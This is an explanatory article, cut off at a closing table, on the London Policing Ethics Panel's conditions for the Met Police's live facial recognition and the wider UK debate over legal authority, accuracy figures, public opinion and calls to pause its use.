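# The London Policing Ethics Panel's facial recognition reports and the UK debate on police use of the technology

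## The London trials and the Ethics Panel's conditions for using facial recognition

Live facial recognition (LFR) uses cameras to compare people's faces, as they pass, with a list of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main police force, tried it ten times between 2016 and 2019 and has used it in ordinary operations since February 2020. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used LFR, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and still no Act of Parliament specifically governed it.

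People have disagreed since the trials about whether the police should have the technology at all, and on what terms. In 2018 and 2019, the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body set up by the Mayor of London to advise on policing ethics, published two reports on the Met's trials. It concluded that the Met could use live facial recognition (LFR) if it met five conditions. Others have argued that Parliament must legislate first, that the police should stop or pause their use of LFR, or that existing law is sufficient.

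### How the system works

Before each deployment (one session at one place), officers put together a watchlist of face images of people they hope to find. Cameras on poles or a police van then stream video of the street to the facial recognition software. The software picks out each face, converts its features into a string of numbers called a template, and compares that template with those of the watchlist images. Each comparison gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

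If a score reaches a preset threshold, the software raises an alert. Officers in a control room, and sometimes officers on the street with handheld devices, compare the passer-by's face with the watchlist image by eye and decide whether to stop the person for an identity check. During the Met's trials, the system discarded templates that matched nobody immediately after processing and kept for 30 days those that had set off an alert. Fussey and Murray (2019), two University of Essex academics who watched the last six trials, took these retention details from the Met's own documents for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

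A higher threshold reduces false alerts, in which the software flags someone who is not the person on the watchlist, but it also causes more missed matches. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Met's software at several settings. According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, the results implied about one false alert for every 6,000 faces at the Met's default threshold of 0.6. There were none at 0.64. At 0.58 and 0.56, false alerts became more common, and the software wrongly matched Black people more often than people of other ethnicities. A force that lowers its threshold to catch more wanted people may therefore also change the ethnic mix of those stopped by mistake.

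The error rate for LFR can be measured as a share of faces scanned or as a share of alerts. In 2024–25 the Met's system raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned, which measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert. The Met scanned more than three million faces, by its own count in Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. As a share of alerts, the rate is about 0.5%, which is the figure an officer needs when deciding whether to believe an alert.

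### Ten trials, 2016 to 2019

The Met first trialled live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, and used it there again in August 2017. It used the system at the Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Whitehall in November 2017, and in June 2018 it helped Humberside Police use it at the docks in Hull. It then held two trials at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, on 28 June and 26 July 2018, two in Soho on consecutive days in December, and two in Romford town centre, the last on 14 February 2019. The ten trials produced 150 alerts in total.

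The trials were live police operations as well as tests. A few volunteers walked past the cameras for the technical evaluation, but nearly everyone else filmed was a member of the public, and a match could lead to arrest. In its statement at the end of the process, reprinted in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the Met stressed that every deployment was overt, with posters, leaflets and officers on hand to explain. It added that the watchlists for the final trials held only people wanted by the Met or the courts for violence-related offences.

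### The panel and its 2018 report

In February 2018 the Greater London Authority's Oversight Committee asked the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, to suspend the Met's use of LFR until it had a proper legal framework and his office had consulted the public. Khan replied that the panel would look at the technology, and the trials continued. The committee's chair, Len Duvall, welcomed Khan's reply in the London Assembly's *Statement on facial recognition technology*.

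Suzanne Shale chaired the panel. The other members were Deborah Bowman, a professor of bioethics, Priya Singh, an executive with a background in medical and legal services, and Leif Wenar, who held a chair in philosophy and law at King's College London. Their advice does not bind the Met. In an April 2026 letter, the Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, said that the use of LFR is a decision for the Met alone, under its operational independence, and that the panel's work helps City Hall decide what to scrutinise.

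The panel published its first report on 20 July 2018, after a six-month investigation. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018) summarises its main finding, that the legal basis for LFR and its regulation lacked clarity. The panel asked the Met to publish its own view of the law before holding another trial, but did not call LFR unlawful or ask for legislation before the trials resumed. Because no national commissioner or framework covered the technology, it also wanted the Met to keep working with the existing commissioners whose remits were closest. Commander Ivan Balhatchet, who led the trials for the Met, accepted that LFR had "no specific legal framework".

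The panel also advised the Met to make information about trials easy to find, explain which questions the trials were meant to answer, and say how it would decide on future uses. It recommended choosing sites to minimise any perception of bias against particular communities. This concern was realistic because two of the first three trials had been at the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture.

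The panel also wanted the Met to tell Londoners that declining to be scanned would not be grounds for suspicion. If crossing the road to avoid the cameras invites a police stop, people have no real choice about taking part. But the rule is hard to reconcile with police work because, as Fussey and Murray explained, an officer may find it suspicious when somebody avoids the cameras, whereas a researcher sees that person as exercising a right not to participate. The Register (2019) reported that the Met had fined a man for covering his face during one of its London tests.

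The panel also had a more basic objection to the design of the trials. It argued that if the Met mainly wanted to know how well LFR could pick out faces in a crowd, it could have run simulations with volunteers. These would have produced baseline figures for false alerts and missed matches without involving the public in a police operation. Testing on the public would have been easier to justify once the Met had exhausted such options, which it had not claimed to have done. The panel accepted that the trials had taught the police something of value, though this was "bought at the price of some public disquiet".

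The Met ran a volunteers-only test in April 2019, after the public trials had ended. Members of its evaluation team told Fussey and Murray that the test held only limited lessons for policing, because findings from such an artificial setting were hard to apply on the street. This is a reasonable argument about the later stages of testing, but a weaker reason for starting at a carnival.

Balhatchet said that the Met had already adopted several of the panel's recommendations and would adopt the rest by the end of July. The Met's written account of its legal powers is dated 23 July 2018, three days after the report. The second Stratford trial took place on 26 July.

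### The 2019 report and its five conditions

The final report followed on 29 May 2019. As the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) sets them out, the panel's conditions for any further use were, in substance:

1. The benefit to public safety is large enough to outweigh any distrust that the technology may cause.
2. Evidence shows that using it will not produce racial or gender bias in police operations.
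3. The police assess and authorise each deployment separately, as necessary and proportionate for a specific policing purpose.
4. Operators have training in the risks of the software and know that they are accountable.
5. The Met and the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime both develop strict guidelines that balance the benefits against the intrusion on the public.

"Proportionate" here means the benefit of a deployment justifies its harm to people's rights. The panel also advised the Met to hold no more trials until it had fully reviewed two independent technical evaluations, which were still under way, and was confident it could meet the conditions.

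Alongside its conditions, the Panel set out a framework for trials of any new police technology. It has 14 questions on engagement, diversity and inclusivity for the Met to consider before a trial goes ahead. The framework seems to generalise the lesson of the 2018 report, that the purpose of a trial and whom it affects should be settled before it starts. The problem extended beyond London. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* describes later research which found that LFR trials by British and European forces lacked rigorous oversight.

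The panel held that the ethical issues were important but "do not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all". But it also said that policing benefits should not come "at the expense of valued liberties", in a passage quoted by Walawalkar (2019) in *Facial Recognition Must Not Create Gender Or Racial Bias*.

A defender of the panel could build a strong case. Most of what people fear from LFR depends on choices the police make: whose faces go on the watchlist, where the van parks, where the threshold is set, and what an officer does after an alert. Conditions can allow a search for people wanted over stabbings while forbidding a scan of everyone at a demonstration, whereas a ban would prevent both. The panel's conditions also require the Met to show that its software is fair and to justify a deployment by more than crime in general. Refusing the technology would also harm the victims of people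 the police might have found. And if the evidence on bias or public trust turns out badly, the conditions themselves provide grounds to stop using LFR.

The conditions are weak because nobody outside the Met decides whether it has met them. The panel told the Met to wait until it was confident that it could meet them, and the Met and the Mayor's office were to produce the guidelines. The trust condition is also difficult to apply because it requires the police to weigh public safety against distrust. There is no agreed measure of either, and the result depends a good deal on whose distrust is counted.

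### What the public thinks

The panel surveyed a weighted sample of more than 1,000 Londoners. Just over 57% thought police use of LFR was acceptable, rising to about 83% when it was used to search for serious offenders. Half said it would make them feel safer, while more than a third had concerns about privacy. Balhatchet welcomed the majority support but accepted that views varied between communities.

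In a City Hall survey from late 2022, published on the London Datastore, 80% of respondents supported using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals. Compared with that overall figure, support was five points lower among Black Londoners, eight points lower among those of mixed ethnicity and seven points higher among Asian Londoners.

The 26-point jump in the panel's own survey shows how much the answer depends on the question, and national polls from the same year vary even more. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, found 49% support for using facial recognition in day-to-day policing, assuming appropriate safeguards. The Home Office cites the same research as showing around 70% support for its use in criminal investigations.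 In October 2019, a poll for the Royal Society of Arts found almost two in three Britons against the police using "artificial intelligence such as facial recognition" to identify suspects, in the words of The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019). Opinion can hardly have moved that far in a few months. A question that mentions a crime draws people's attention to the benefit, and one that leads with artificial intelligence probably draws it away.

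A later Home Office survey, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), had the most careful sampling. Researchers drew a random sample from a panel recruited by postal address, with extra invitations to ethnic minority groups and residents of South Wales, where the police use the technology heavily. They invited 9,676 people in England and Wales, and 3,920 gave usable answers in January 2025. Of these, 64% supported police use of facial recognition in general and 11% opposed it.

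Of the respondents, 88% found LFR acceptable for locating suspects, including 59% who said "always" or "usually" and 29% who said only "sometimes". Approval varied widely by place, from 81% for airports to 61% for high streets and shopping centres and 37% for residential streets. Respondents read a fairly reassuring description, in which an officer reviews the match before approaching anyone and there is no mention of mistakes. Only a quarter had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use beforehand, so the description probably had a strong influence on their answers.

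The differences between groups matter for the panel's trust condition. People aged 55 and over and White respondents were more likely to support police use, while people aged 16 to 34 and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. Support was 81% among those who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. About one in five said they would avoid, or think about avoiding, an area where LFR was running, and ethnic minority respondents were more likely to say so. A national majority can therefore support police use even if trust falls seriously in the neighbourhoods where the police most need it.

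*Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, from King's College London, reports a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 UK adults, carried out with the civil liberties group Liberty. The survey covered matters that the headline results of the Home Office's survey leave out, including what people know of the law, who they think belongs on a watchlist and what might change their minds. It found significant gaps in public awareness of how little regulation there is. POST describes the two surveys' results as similar, although Liberty campaigns against LFR and the Home Office funds its expansion.

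When asked about safeguards, many people attach conditions to police use of facial recognition. In a 2026 Opinium poll of Londoners, 70% backed police use of the technology, but more than half wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, according to the Enfield Dispatch's *Proper oversight needed for police using facial recognition technology*. Face Int, a facial recognition company, paid for the poll. In Liberty's polling, published in July 2026, more than four in ten said the police should use it only once laws were in place. The surveys fit the panel's position of conditional acceptance better than a ban or unrestricted police use, but they cannot show that the Met has met the conditions.

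### What the Met did with the advice

In May 2019 the Met said its trials were finished and that it would consider the panel's report carefully before deciding anything. Sophie Linden, then Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, promised to work with the Met to ensure it addressed the panel's recommendations before any further deployment. The Mayor gave the London Assembly the same assurance that August.

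On 24 January 2020, the Met announced that it would start using LFR operationally within four weeks. Cameras would go where intelligence suggested that serious offenders were most likely to be. Thompson (2020) reported in *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition* that each deployment would have its own watchlist of up to 2,500 people, mostly those suspected of serious violence, gun and knife crime, and child sexual exploitation. The separate watchlists and the focus on serious crime are broadly consistent with the panel's third condition. The advice to hold no more trials before reviewing the evaluations no longer applied, because the new deployments were operational.

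The Met first used facial recognition operationally in Stratford on 11 February 2020. The same day, London Assembly member Siân Berry complained that the Met was going ahead "without satisfying the conditions" (London Assembly, *Met facial going live today 'yet another infringement of basic rights'*, 2020).

That charge is hard to check condition by condition because the Met's web page on facial recognition has no point-by-point response to the panel. The page links to relevant material, including an LFR policy, a legal mandate, an annual report and papers on accuracy and bias. The policy sets out how officers authorise each deployment, and the Met publishes the location, alerts and arrests afterwards, which partly meets the condition on authorisation. On guidelines, Comer-Schwartz describes City Hall's role as observing the Met's facial recognition board and offering support and challenge,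 but mentions none written by the Mayor's office.

The Met and City Hall now cite the National Physical Laboratory's study as evidence on bias. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) dates the study to 5 April 2023, more than three years after operational use began. Comer-Schwartz relies on it to say that the software shows no statistically significant bias at the Met's threshold, though the sentence in the letter is missing the word "not" and, as printed, states the opposite. Arrest figures and opinion surveys both bear on the trust condition, but the documents on the Met's page include no dedicated assessment weighing one against the other.

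## The case for new law first: the Essex report, the Information Commissioner and the Ryder Review

The panel left it to the Met to decide when it was ready to use LFR again. In July 2019, a few weeks after the panel's final report, Fussey and Murray published findings that suggested this gave the Met too much discretion. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would rule the trials unlawful if someone challenged them, partly because no law clearly authorised the trials. The Information Commissioner and the barrister Matthew Ryder later called for new rules by different routes, and disagreed about what the police should do in the meantime.

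### What the Essex researchers found

The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of academic research, paid for the study. Fussey led the fieldwork, sitting with officers in the control room as alerts came in, talking to the teams who made the stops, and attending briefings and debriefings. Murray led the legal analysis, working largely from the Met's documents. They also interviewed regulators and campaigners. The Met did not refuse any interview requests, but it chose not to respond to a draft.

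Even responsibility for oversight was unclear. The Met's documents named the Biometrics Commissioner as one of three regulators of its LFR use, but the Commissioner's office told the researchers that this role was outside its legal remit.

Fussey and Murray judged only the Met's trials. They drew no conclusion about whether police use of LFR is lawful or desirable in general. They also arrived after the fourth trial, so they could not examine in detail the decision to start the trials.

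Their main legal objection concerned the Met's authority to use LFR. Human rights law allows the police to interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", which means under rules that are public, foreseeable and tight enough to prevent arbitrary use. The Met cited six sources of law, but Fussey and Murray argued that four could not authorise LFR, because they either regulate how the police use it or deal with other matters, such as public access to information. The other two were a provision of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 about a code of practice for surveillance cameras, and the common law, under which the police have general duties to prevent crime and keep order.

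They thought both were too vague. The European Court of Human Rights had held in an earlier British case that more invasive measures, such as taking body samples, need express legal authority. That case was about covert surveillance, and the Met used LFR openly, so the argument depends on treating invasiveness as more important than secrecy. The earliest account of the Met's legal powers that the researchers obtained dated from after the first five trials.

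An interference with privacy must also be necessary in a democratic society, and Fussey and Murray found the Met's reasoning on this thin. The Met classed LFR as "non-intrusive", consistent with the definition in surveillance law, but then seemed to treat it as harmless. Its proportionality analysis largely ignored people the cameras scanned who were not on the watchlist, and people the software flagged by mistake. Greater Manchester Police, by contrast, had stopped taking part in an LFR scheme at a shopping centre, where the cameras would have scanned everybody to find a tiny group.

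The watchlists were loosely defined. Officers described the people on them as "wanted", which could mean that a court had issued a warrant or only that the police wanted to question them. Some officers said that entries came straight from a crime-reporting database containing unfiltered statements by victims and witnesses, though others in the Met disputed this. From December 2018 the Met limited the lists to people wanted for violent offences, but staff still had to assemble each list by hand from several databases, and entries went out of date. At the first Romford trial, the system correctly identified the same person twice in one afternoon, although the police no longer wanted them.

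Fussey and Murray shared the panel's worry about mixing research with police work. The Met had a plan for measuring the software's technical performance, but no clear plan for finding out whether LFR was useful to the police or how it affected communities. When the two purposes conflicted, policing took priority. The first Romford trial ended early because too many officers were busy with arrests of people who had refused to walk past the cameras.

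The researchers also found a "presumption to intervene". Officers heard in briefings that an alert alone did not establish identity, but at one briefing an officer described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether an alert was credible, and every time they did, the officers tried to stop the person.

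Handheld devices made this worse. At the second Romford trial, officers on the street received alerts at the same time as the control room. They often overruled the control room's decisions to leave somebody alone, but never its decisions to stop somebody. The street officers made the decisive choice at least five times, and found the right person twice. A human check is meant to protect people from the software's mistakes, but it protects them much less if either team can order a stop that the other cannot prevent.

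### Three ways to count mistakes

The software raised 46 alerts over the six trials. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat alert for the same person. Their trial-by-trial records account for the remaining 42 as follows.

| Trial | Alerts counted | Rejected by officers | Lost in the crowd | Wrong person | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
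| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts and tried to stop someone in response to the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22, finding that eight had been matched correctly and 14 incorrectly. The first five people they stopped, all in Stratford, had been matched incorrectly.

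Eight correct matches out of 42 alerts is 19%, the rate that matters to an officer receiving an alert. It is a minimum, because nobody checked the identity of the 20 people whom officers dismissed or lost. If the software had been right about all 20, the figure would be 67%. That is very unlikely, because some of the rejected alerts paired people of different sexes or ethnicities. The true figure is probably much nearer 19%.

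Eight of the 22 completed stops (36%) were correct matches. This is the more useful figure for judging whether the whole operation treats people fairly, because it covers both the software and the officers. Officers' screening raised the share of correct matches, but nearly two in three people they stopped were still the wrong person. Two of the eight correct matches also came from out-of-date watchlist entries.

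The Met's much lower error rate comes from dividing false alerts by every face scanned, which measures the risk to a passer-by. Suppose the cameras scanned 30,000 faces during the six trials, and that the 16 rejected alerts were all false, as were the 14 that led to mistaken stops. The error rate would be 30 in 30,000, or 0.1%. If all 42 alerts had been false, it would have risen only to 0.14%. The measure is accurate, but it is almost the same for a system whose alerts are usually wrong as for one whose alerts are always wrong, because nearly everybody who passes a camera sets off no alert.

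The share of correct alerts also has a weakness, because it depends on how many wanted people happen to walk past. Good software can score badly when few do. Evaluators of the South Wales trials used another definition of error, counting an alert as false if officers rejected it. By that definition, the Met's false alert rate would be 38% (16 out of 42), and the alerts that led to 14 people being wrongly stopped would count as successes.

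The sample is so small that one more correct stop in place of a mistaken one would have raised the 36% to 41%. The Met also ran all six trials at a threshold of 0.55, lower than its later default. Fussey and Murray give similarity scores for the Soho and Romford alerts. At a threshold of 0.61, only seven of the 37 alerts counted in those trials would have remained, six of them confirmed as correct. The Met would have avoided all nine mistaken stops and lost two correct ones. Much of the poor record therefore seems to have come from a setting the Met could change, although it is easy to choose a good threshold in hindsight. This makes the trial results weak evidence about the accuracy of later deployments, but the objection about legal authority does not depend on them.

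### The Information Commissioner's opinion

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had been investigating the trials in London and South Wales. The Commissioner set out her conclusions in the *Information Commissioner's Opinion* of 31 October 2019.

The starting point was that LFR involves "sensitive processing" of every face it analyses. This legal category covers the use of biometric data (measurements of a person's body) to identify an individual. It applies even if the face matches nobody and the police delete the template immediately. The Met's prompt deletion therefore reduces the intrusion on passers-by, but the law still applies to the scanning of their faces.

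The processing must therefore be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, a higher bar than "necessary". A force has to explain why less intrusive methods would not do and why the benefit justifies scanning so many people. The Commissioner expected a force to record this reasoning in a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights, before every deployment. The assessment should include a baseline for false matches and explain why the force believed it could keep to that baseline. To show that LFR works, the police should be able to point to a real benefit to the public, such as finding and convicting a serious offender, and not only to a count of arrests.

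The Commissioner also thought it "highly unlikely" that passers-by could give valid consent. The Met had treated consent, informed by its signs and leaflets, as fundamental to its trials. But Fussey and Murray found that avoiding the cameras could mean anything from crossing the road to an 18-minute detour. If consent cannot justify the scan, the police have to show that it is strictly necessary, however good their signs are.

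The Commissioner still accepted that police could lawfully use LFR under existing legislation if a deployment was targeted, limited in time and based on intelligence, such as a search for a known terrorist suspect or violent criminal in a specific area. Scanning thousands of people to find a few suspected of minor offences was much less likely to be lawful. The Commissioner also said that watchlists should be limited in size and that it would be harder to justify including people wanted for minor offences.

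But she called on the government to introduce a binding statutory code "at the earliest opportunity", with clearer limits on necessity and proportionality, rather than leave these judgements to each force. She argued that forces would reach different answers as more of them adopted LFR, making the law less predictable for the public.

She had already put some of her concerns to the High Court in the *Bridges* case, a challenge to South Wales Police's use of LFR. The court agreed with her that every scan involved sensitive processing and that the police could rely on their common law powers. In her view, the force had not adequately targeted its use of LFR, tied its choice of locations to a specific cause or suspicion, or explained why it had ruled out less intrusive methods. The court disagreed and found that the two deployments before it were strictly necessary.

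The court also found the existing legal framework sufficient but accepted that the government could codify it further. The Commissioner respected the decision but said it was not a "blanket authorisation", and urged forces to meet higher standards than the court had required. The Court of Appeal later overturned the finding that the framework was sufficient.

The regulator still wants clearer law, though it now puts more weight on the technology's benefits. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asked what new legislation should cover. In its reply, *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supports responsible police use and asks Parliament to put specific rules in the legislation itself. If ministers prefer codes of practice, the ICO wants the Secretary of State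 to write them, Parliament to approve them and the law to require consultation with the ICO. It points out that regulators usually cannot enforce a code directly and must rely on the legislation behind it.

The ICO also wants any new rules to build on data protection law, and warns that a new regulator could contradict existing ones. The ICO has an obvious interest in protecting its own role, but the warning is reasonable, because a force that receives two inconsistent sets of instructions is not much better off than one with vague instructions.

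### The Ryder Review

In July 2019 a House of Commons committee called for an independent review of how organisations use and keep biometric data. Six months later the government had not responded, so the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned one itself. Ryder (2022) published the result, *The Ryder Review*, in June of that year. The Institute paid for the work but did not direct it.

Ryder's team studied the law and earlier research, took advice from a board of specialists, and interviewed 24 people between September 2020 and February 2021. The interviewees included representatives of the Met, the ICO, Liberty and Big Brother Watch, as well as Home Office ministers. Nearly all said that the legal framework was not fit for purpose. Agreement among such a range of people is significant, though they could easily agree that the law was unclear and still want very different replacements.

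In his foreword, Ryder feared that biometric technology would spread faster than the law could respond, as had happened with DNA. In 1998 the police unlawfully kept a sample from a man accused of burglary, and later used it to identify him as the perpetrator of a rape. Parliament responded in 2001 by allowing the police to keep DNA almost indefinitely, and within a few years Britain had the world's largest DNA database, including samples from children and people who had never been charged. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK in 2008, but Parliament did not pass corrective legislation until 2012.

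The comparison is imperfect because LFR does not keep the templates of people who match nobody. It also shows why the police want such tools, since the unlawfully kept sample led to a rapist's conviction. But it is good evidence that Parliament can take a decade to undo a practice once the police depend on it.

Ryder made ten recommendations. He called for a new, technology-neutral statute that sets out what public and private bodies must do before using biometrics on the public (recommendation 1). The statute should also cover systems that sort people into categories, such as race or sex, without identifying them (2). Codes of practice should add detailed duties for particular sectors or technologies (3), starting with a legally binding code for LFR as soon as possible (4). All use of LFR in public should stop until both the statute and the LFR code are in place (5). Existing duties under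 human rights, equality and data protection law should remain (6).

The seventh recommendation called for a national Biometrics Ethics Board to advise public bodies, building on what Ryder called the "good practice" of the London panel and a similar arrangement in the West Midlands. The eighth called for the board to publish its advice, and for any public body that went against it to explain why publicly, within 14 days and before deployment. The last two called for simpler, properly funded regulation and for more research on private companies, few of which had engaged with the review.

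In *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute made its own demands for comprehensive legislation, an independent regulator, and standards of accuracy and proportionality for high-stakes uses. It also called for an immediate moratorium, until legislation passes, on "one-to-many" identification in public services, in which software compares a face with many others. George King, who worked for the Institute, described the moratorium as covering publicly accessible spaces and gave LFR as an example.

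In May 2025 the Institute published a new study. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that the study found police guidance, including the Met's own LFR policy, met only some of the requirements that followed from *Bridges*. The gaps left it unclear whether current use was lawful, particularly for permanently installed cameras. Nuala Polo, who leads the Institute's UK policy work, told Computer Weekly that police claims to be acting lawfully were almost impossible to assess without a court case after the event. The Institute again called for an independent regulator and risk-based legislation, and MLex's *UK must overhaul 'legal gray area' for biometrics* (2025) reports that it recommended following the risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

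### Legal rules or police conditions

The panel and its successors wanted fairly similar conditions on deployment. The panel wanted the police to authorise each deployment separately as necessary and proportionate, which is much the same as the Commissioner's test of strict necessity. But the panel relied on the police to apply its conditions to themselves. The ICO can issue enforcement notices and fines when a force breaks data protection law, and a court can declare a deployment unlawful. Ryder's ethics board would have had no veto, but a force could not simply have ignored its advice.

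New law would not necessarily mean less facial recognition. Parliament could pass a clear, public statute that lets the police scan almost any crowd, and this would largely remedy the lack of authority that Fussey and Murray identified. Protection for passers-by would then depend on how strictly the statute and the courts applied the tests of necessity and proportionality. The content of the law therefore matters at least as much as its existence, and the Commissioner's opinion is more helpful on content than the Essex report because it describes the kinds of deployment and watchlist that are likely to pass those tests.

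The three disagree more sharply about whether police should use LFR before new law is in force. Fussey and Murray took no position on future use in general, and the Commissioner would have let targeted deployments continue while the government wrote a code. Only Ryder made suspension the rule until new law was in force. Suspension is the most reliable way to prevent unlawful use, and it would have given ministers who wanted LFR a reason to legislate quickly. If they had not legislated, a suspension that began in June 2022 would still have been in place more than four years later, and the police would have lost any arrests that only LFR could have produced.

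The Commissioner's approach avoids that drawback, but it depends on each force applying a strict test consistently without a code to guide it, and she doubted that forces would do so.

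## The case for stopping or pausing use, and the police reply

Ryder wanted the police to suspend LFR until Parliament had legislated. In 2019 Liberty and Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, wanted them to stop using it altogether. When the panel published its final report that May, Liberty's lawyer Megan Goulding said it "rightly" recognised several of the risks, but she concluded that facial recognition "has no place on our streets", in a statement quoted by Walawalkar.

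Big Brother Watch responded two days later with *Police ethics panel says facial recognition should not be used* (2019), whose headline continues "at the expense of valued liberties". The group repeated its view that public surveillance with LFR is "inherently disproportionate", and said it would seek to go to court if the Met carried on. On this view, the panel's conditions would help little, because better training and stricter guidelines cannot remove a harm that comes from scanning everyone.

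### What the campaigners object to

People in Britain do not generally have to tell the police who they are, but an LFR camera checks everybody who walks past. In Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026), the group's Jack Coulson compared this to a "papers, please" society. A defender of LFR can reply that prompt deletion limits the intrusion, and that officers have always looked out for wanted people in crowds. The comparison with an officer's memory is weak, because a busy session can check 20,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 18,000, which makes 360 million comparisons in an afternoon.

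Goulding also argued that LFR would make people monitor where they go and with whom, which would weaken freedom of expression. The evidence is indirect. About one in five people told the Home Office they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with LFR, but that does not show how many would stay away from a march. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of sessions from January to mid-October, classes nearly all of them as visits to crime hotspots. Fifteen entries are for events, eight of them at sites around Notting Hill on the Carnival weekend. The log names only two events, both football matches, so the public cannot tell from it if any of the others was a protest. Wilding and Dathan's *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (2026) reported that at least one force outside London had discussed using drone cameras to identify protesters.

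The campaigners say LFR does more harm to ethnic minorities, partly because of software errors and partly because of where the police take the cameras. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using LFR, found that the Met uses it disproportionately in areas with larger Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity populations than the London average (Garbett, 2026, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*). According to SW Londoner, the Met attributes ethnic imbalances in alerts to its focus on crime hotspots, but LFR arrests do not follow the distribution of offences across London.

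The Met's definition of a hotspot limits where officers can set up within a command's area, but not how often they go there. In the version Garbett quotes, a hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the upper quartile for the local police command, so every command has hotspots. The 2026 log has 30 sessions at North End in Croydon and two in Richmond. Croydon may well need more visits, but the definition alone cannot show that it needs 15 times as many.

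The campaigners' best-supported claim is that police use of LFR grows once it is permitted. Garbett counted three deployments in 2020, 23 in 2023 and 231 in 2025, and the 2026 log had nearly 300 entries by 16 October. Newham council voted against LFR in the borough in January 2023, and the Met had since used it there 31 times when Garbett wrote.

Watchlists have grown too, from a maximum of 2,500 people in 2020 to more than 18,500 entries in October 2026. The Met says it tailors each list to the deployment. Yet on 15 October the list at Marble Arch had 18,525 entries and the one in Croydon had 18,527. The two lists could contain different people, but it seems more likely that officers start with one London-wide list and change little. If so, the practice would fit poorly with the panel's condition that the police justify each deployment separately.

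### From a ban to a pause

In 2019 the campaigners could also argue that LFR did not work. Big Brother Watch published freedom of information figures showing that 96% of the Met's alerts had picked out the wrong person across the eight trials before Romford, held between 2016 and 2018. After the Essex report that July, the group's director, Silkie Carlo, called the technology "inaccurate, lawless" and said the police must urgently stop using it (Big Brother Watch, *Damning independent report on Metropolitan Police facial recognition*, 2019).

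The accuracy argument is now much weaker. The Met's 2026 log lists about 2,900 alerts, of which the Met confirmed 17 (0.6%) as false. This figure and the 96% are both shares of alerts, so the improvement does not come from measuring errors against faces scanned instead. The log also includes about 50 alerts that the Met counts as true but did not confirm. If all of those were wrong, the rate would still be a little over 2%.

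The groups' demands have become more conditional. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, said in June 2026 that the Met should "pause their use of the technology, not expand it" until a law was in place. Hart asked for clear and consistent rules on how the police use LFR, which assumes that they will use it. In July Big Brother Watch called for a halt until Parliament passed strict laws. By November it was asking the police to halt new deployments "at least until" there was a law to govern "if, and how" they use the technology, so it has not given up on a ban.

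The change probably reflects the government's promise of legislation as well as the better accuracy figures. It brings both groups close to Ryder's position, although they could still oppose a statute he would accept.

Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, objects to pauses as well as bans. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), he argues that both reduce arrests and prevent the police from gathering the evidence that good rules require. The argument has some merit, because the main test of the Met's software took place alongside live deployments. But it holds only if the police collect the right evidence while they use the technology.

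### The Met's case

The Met argues that LFR finds wanted people quickly, with very few mistakes and little trouble for anyone else. Its latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. More than a quarter of the arrests in that year were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The system flagged ten people by mistake. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

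The Met then tried fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, mounting them on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. Staff monitored the pictures remotely, which freed the vans for use elsewhere. The cameras ran only when officers were there to respond. The table compares the results, from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, with the annual figures and the totals from the 2026 log, which includes the last three months of the pilot.

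| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | Not published | 1 | 173 |
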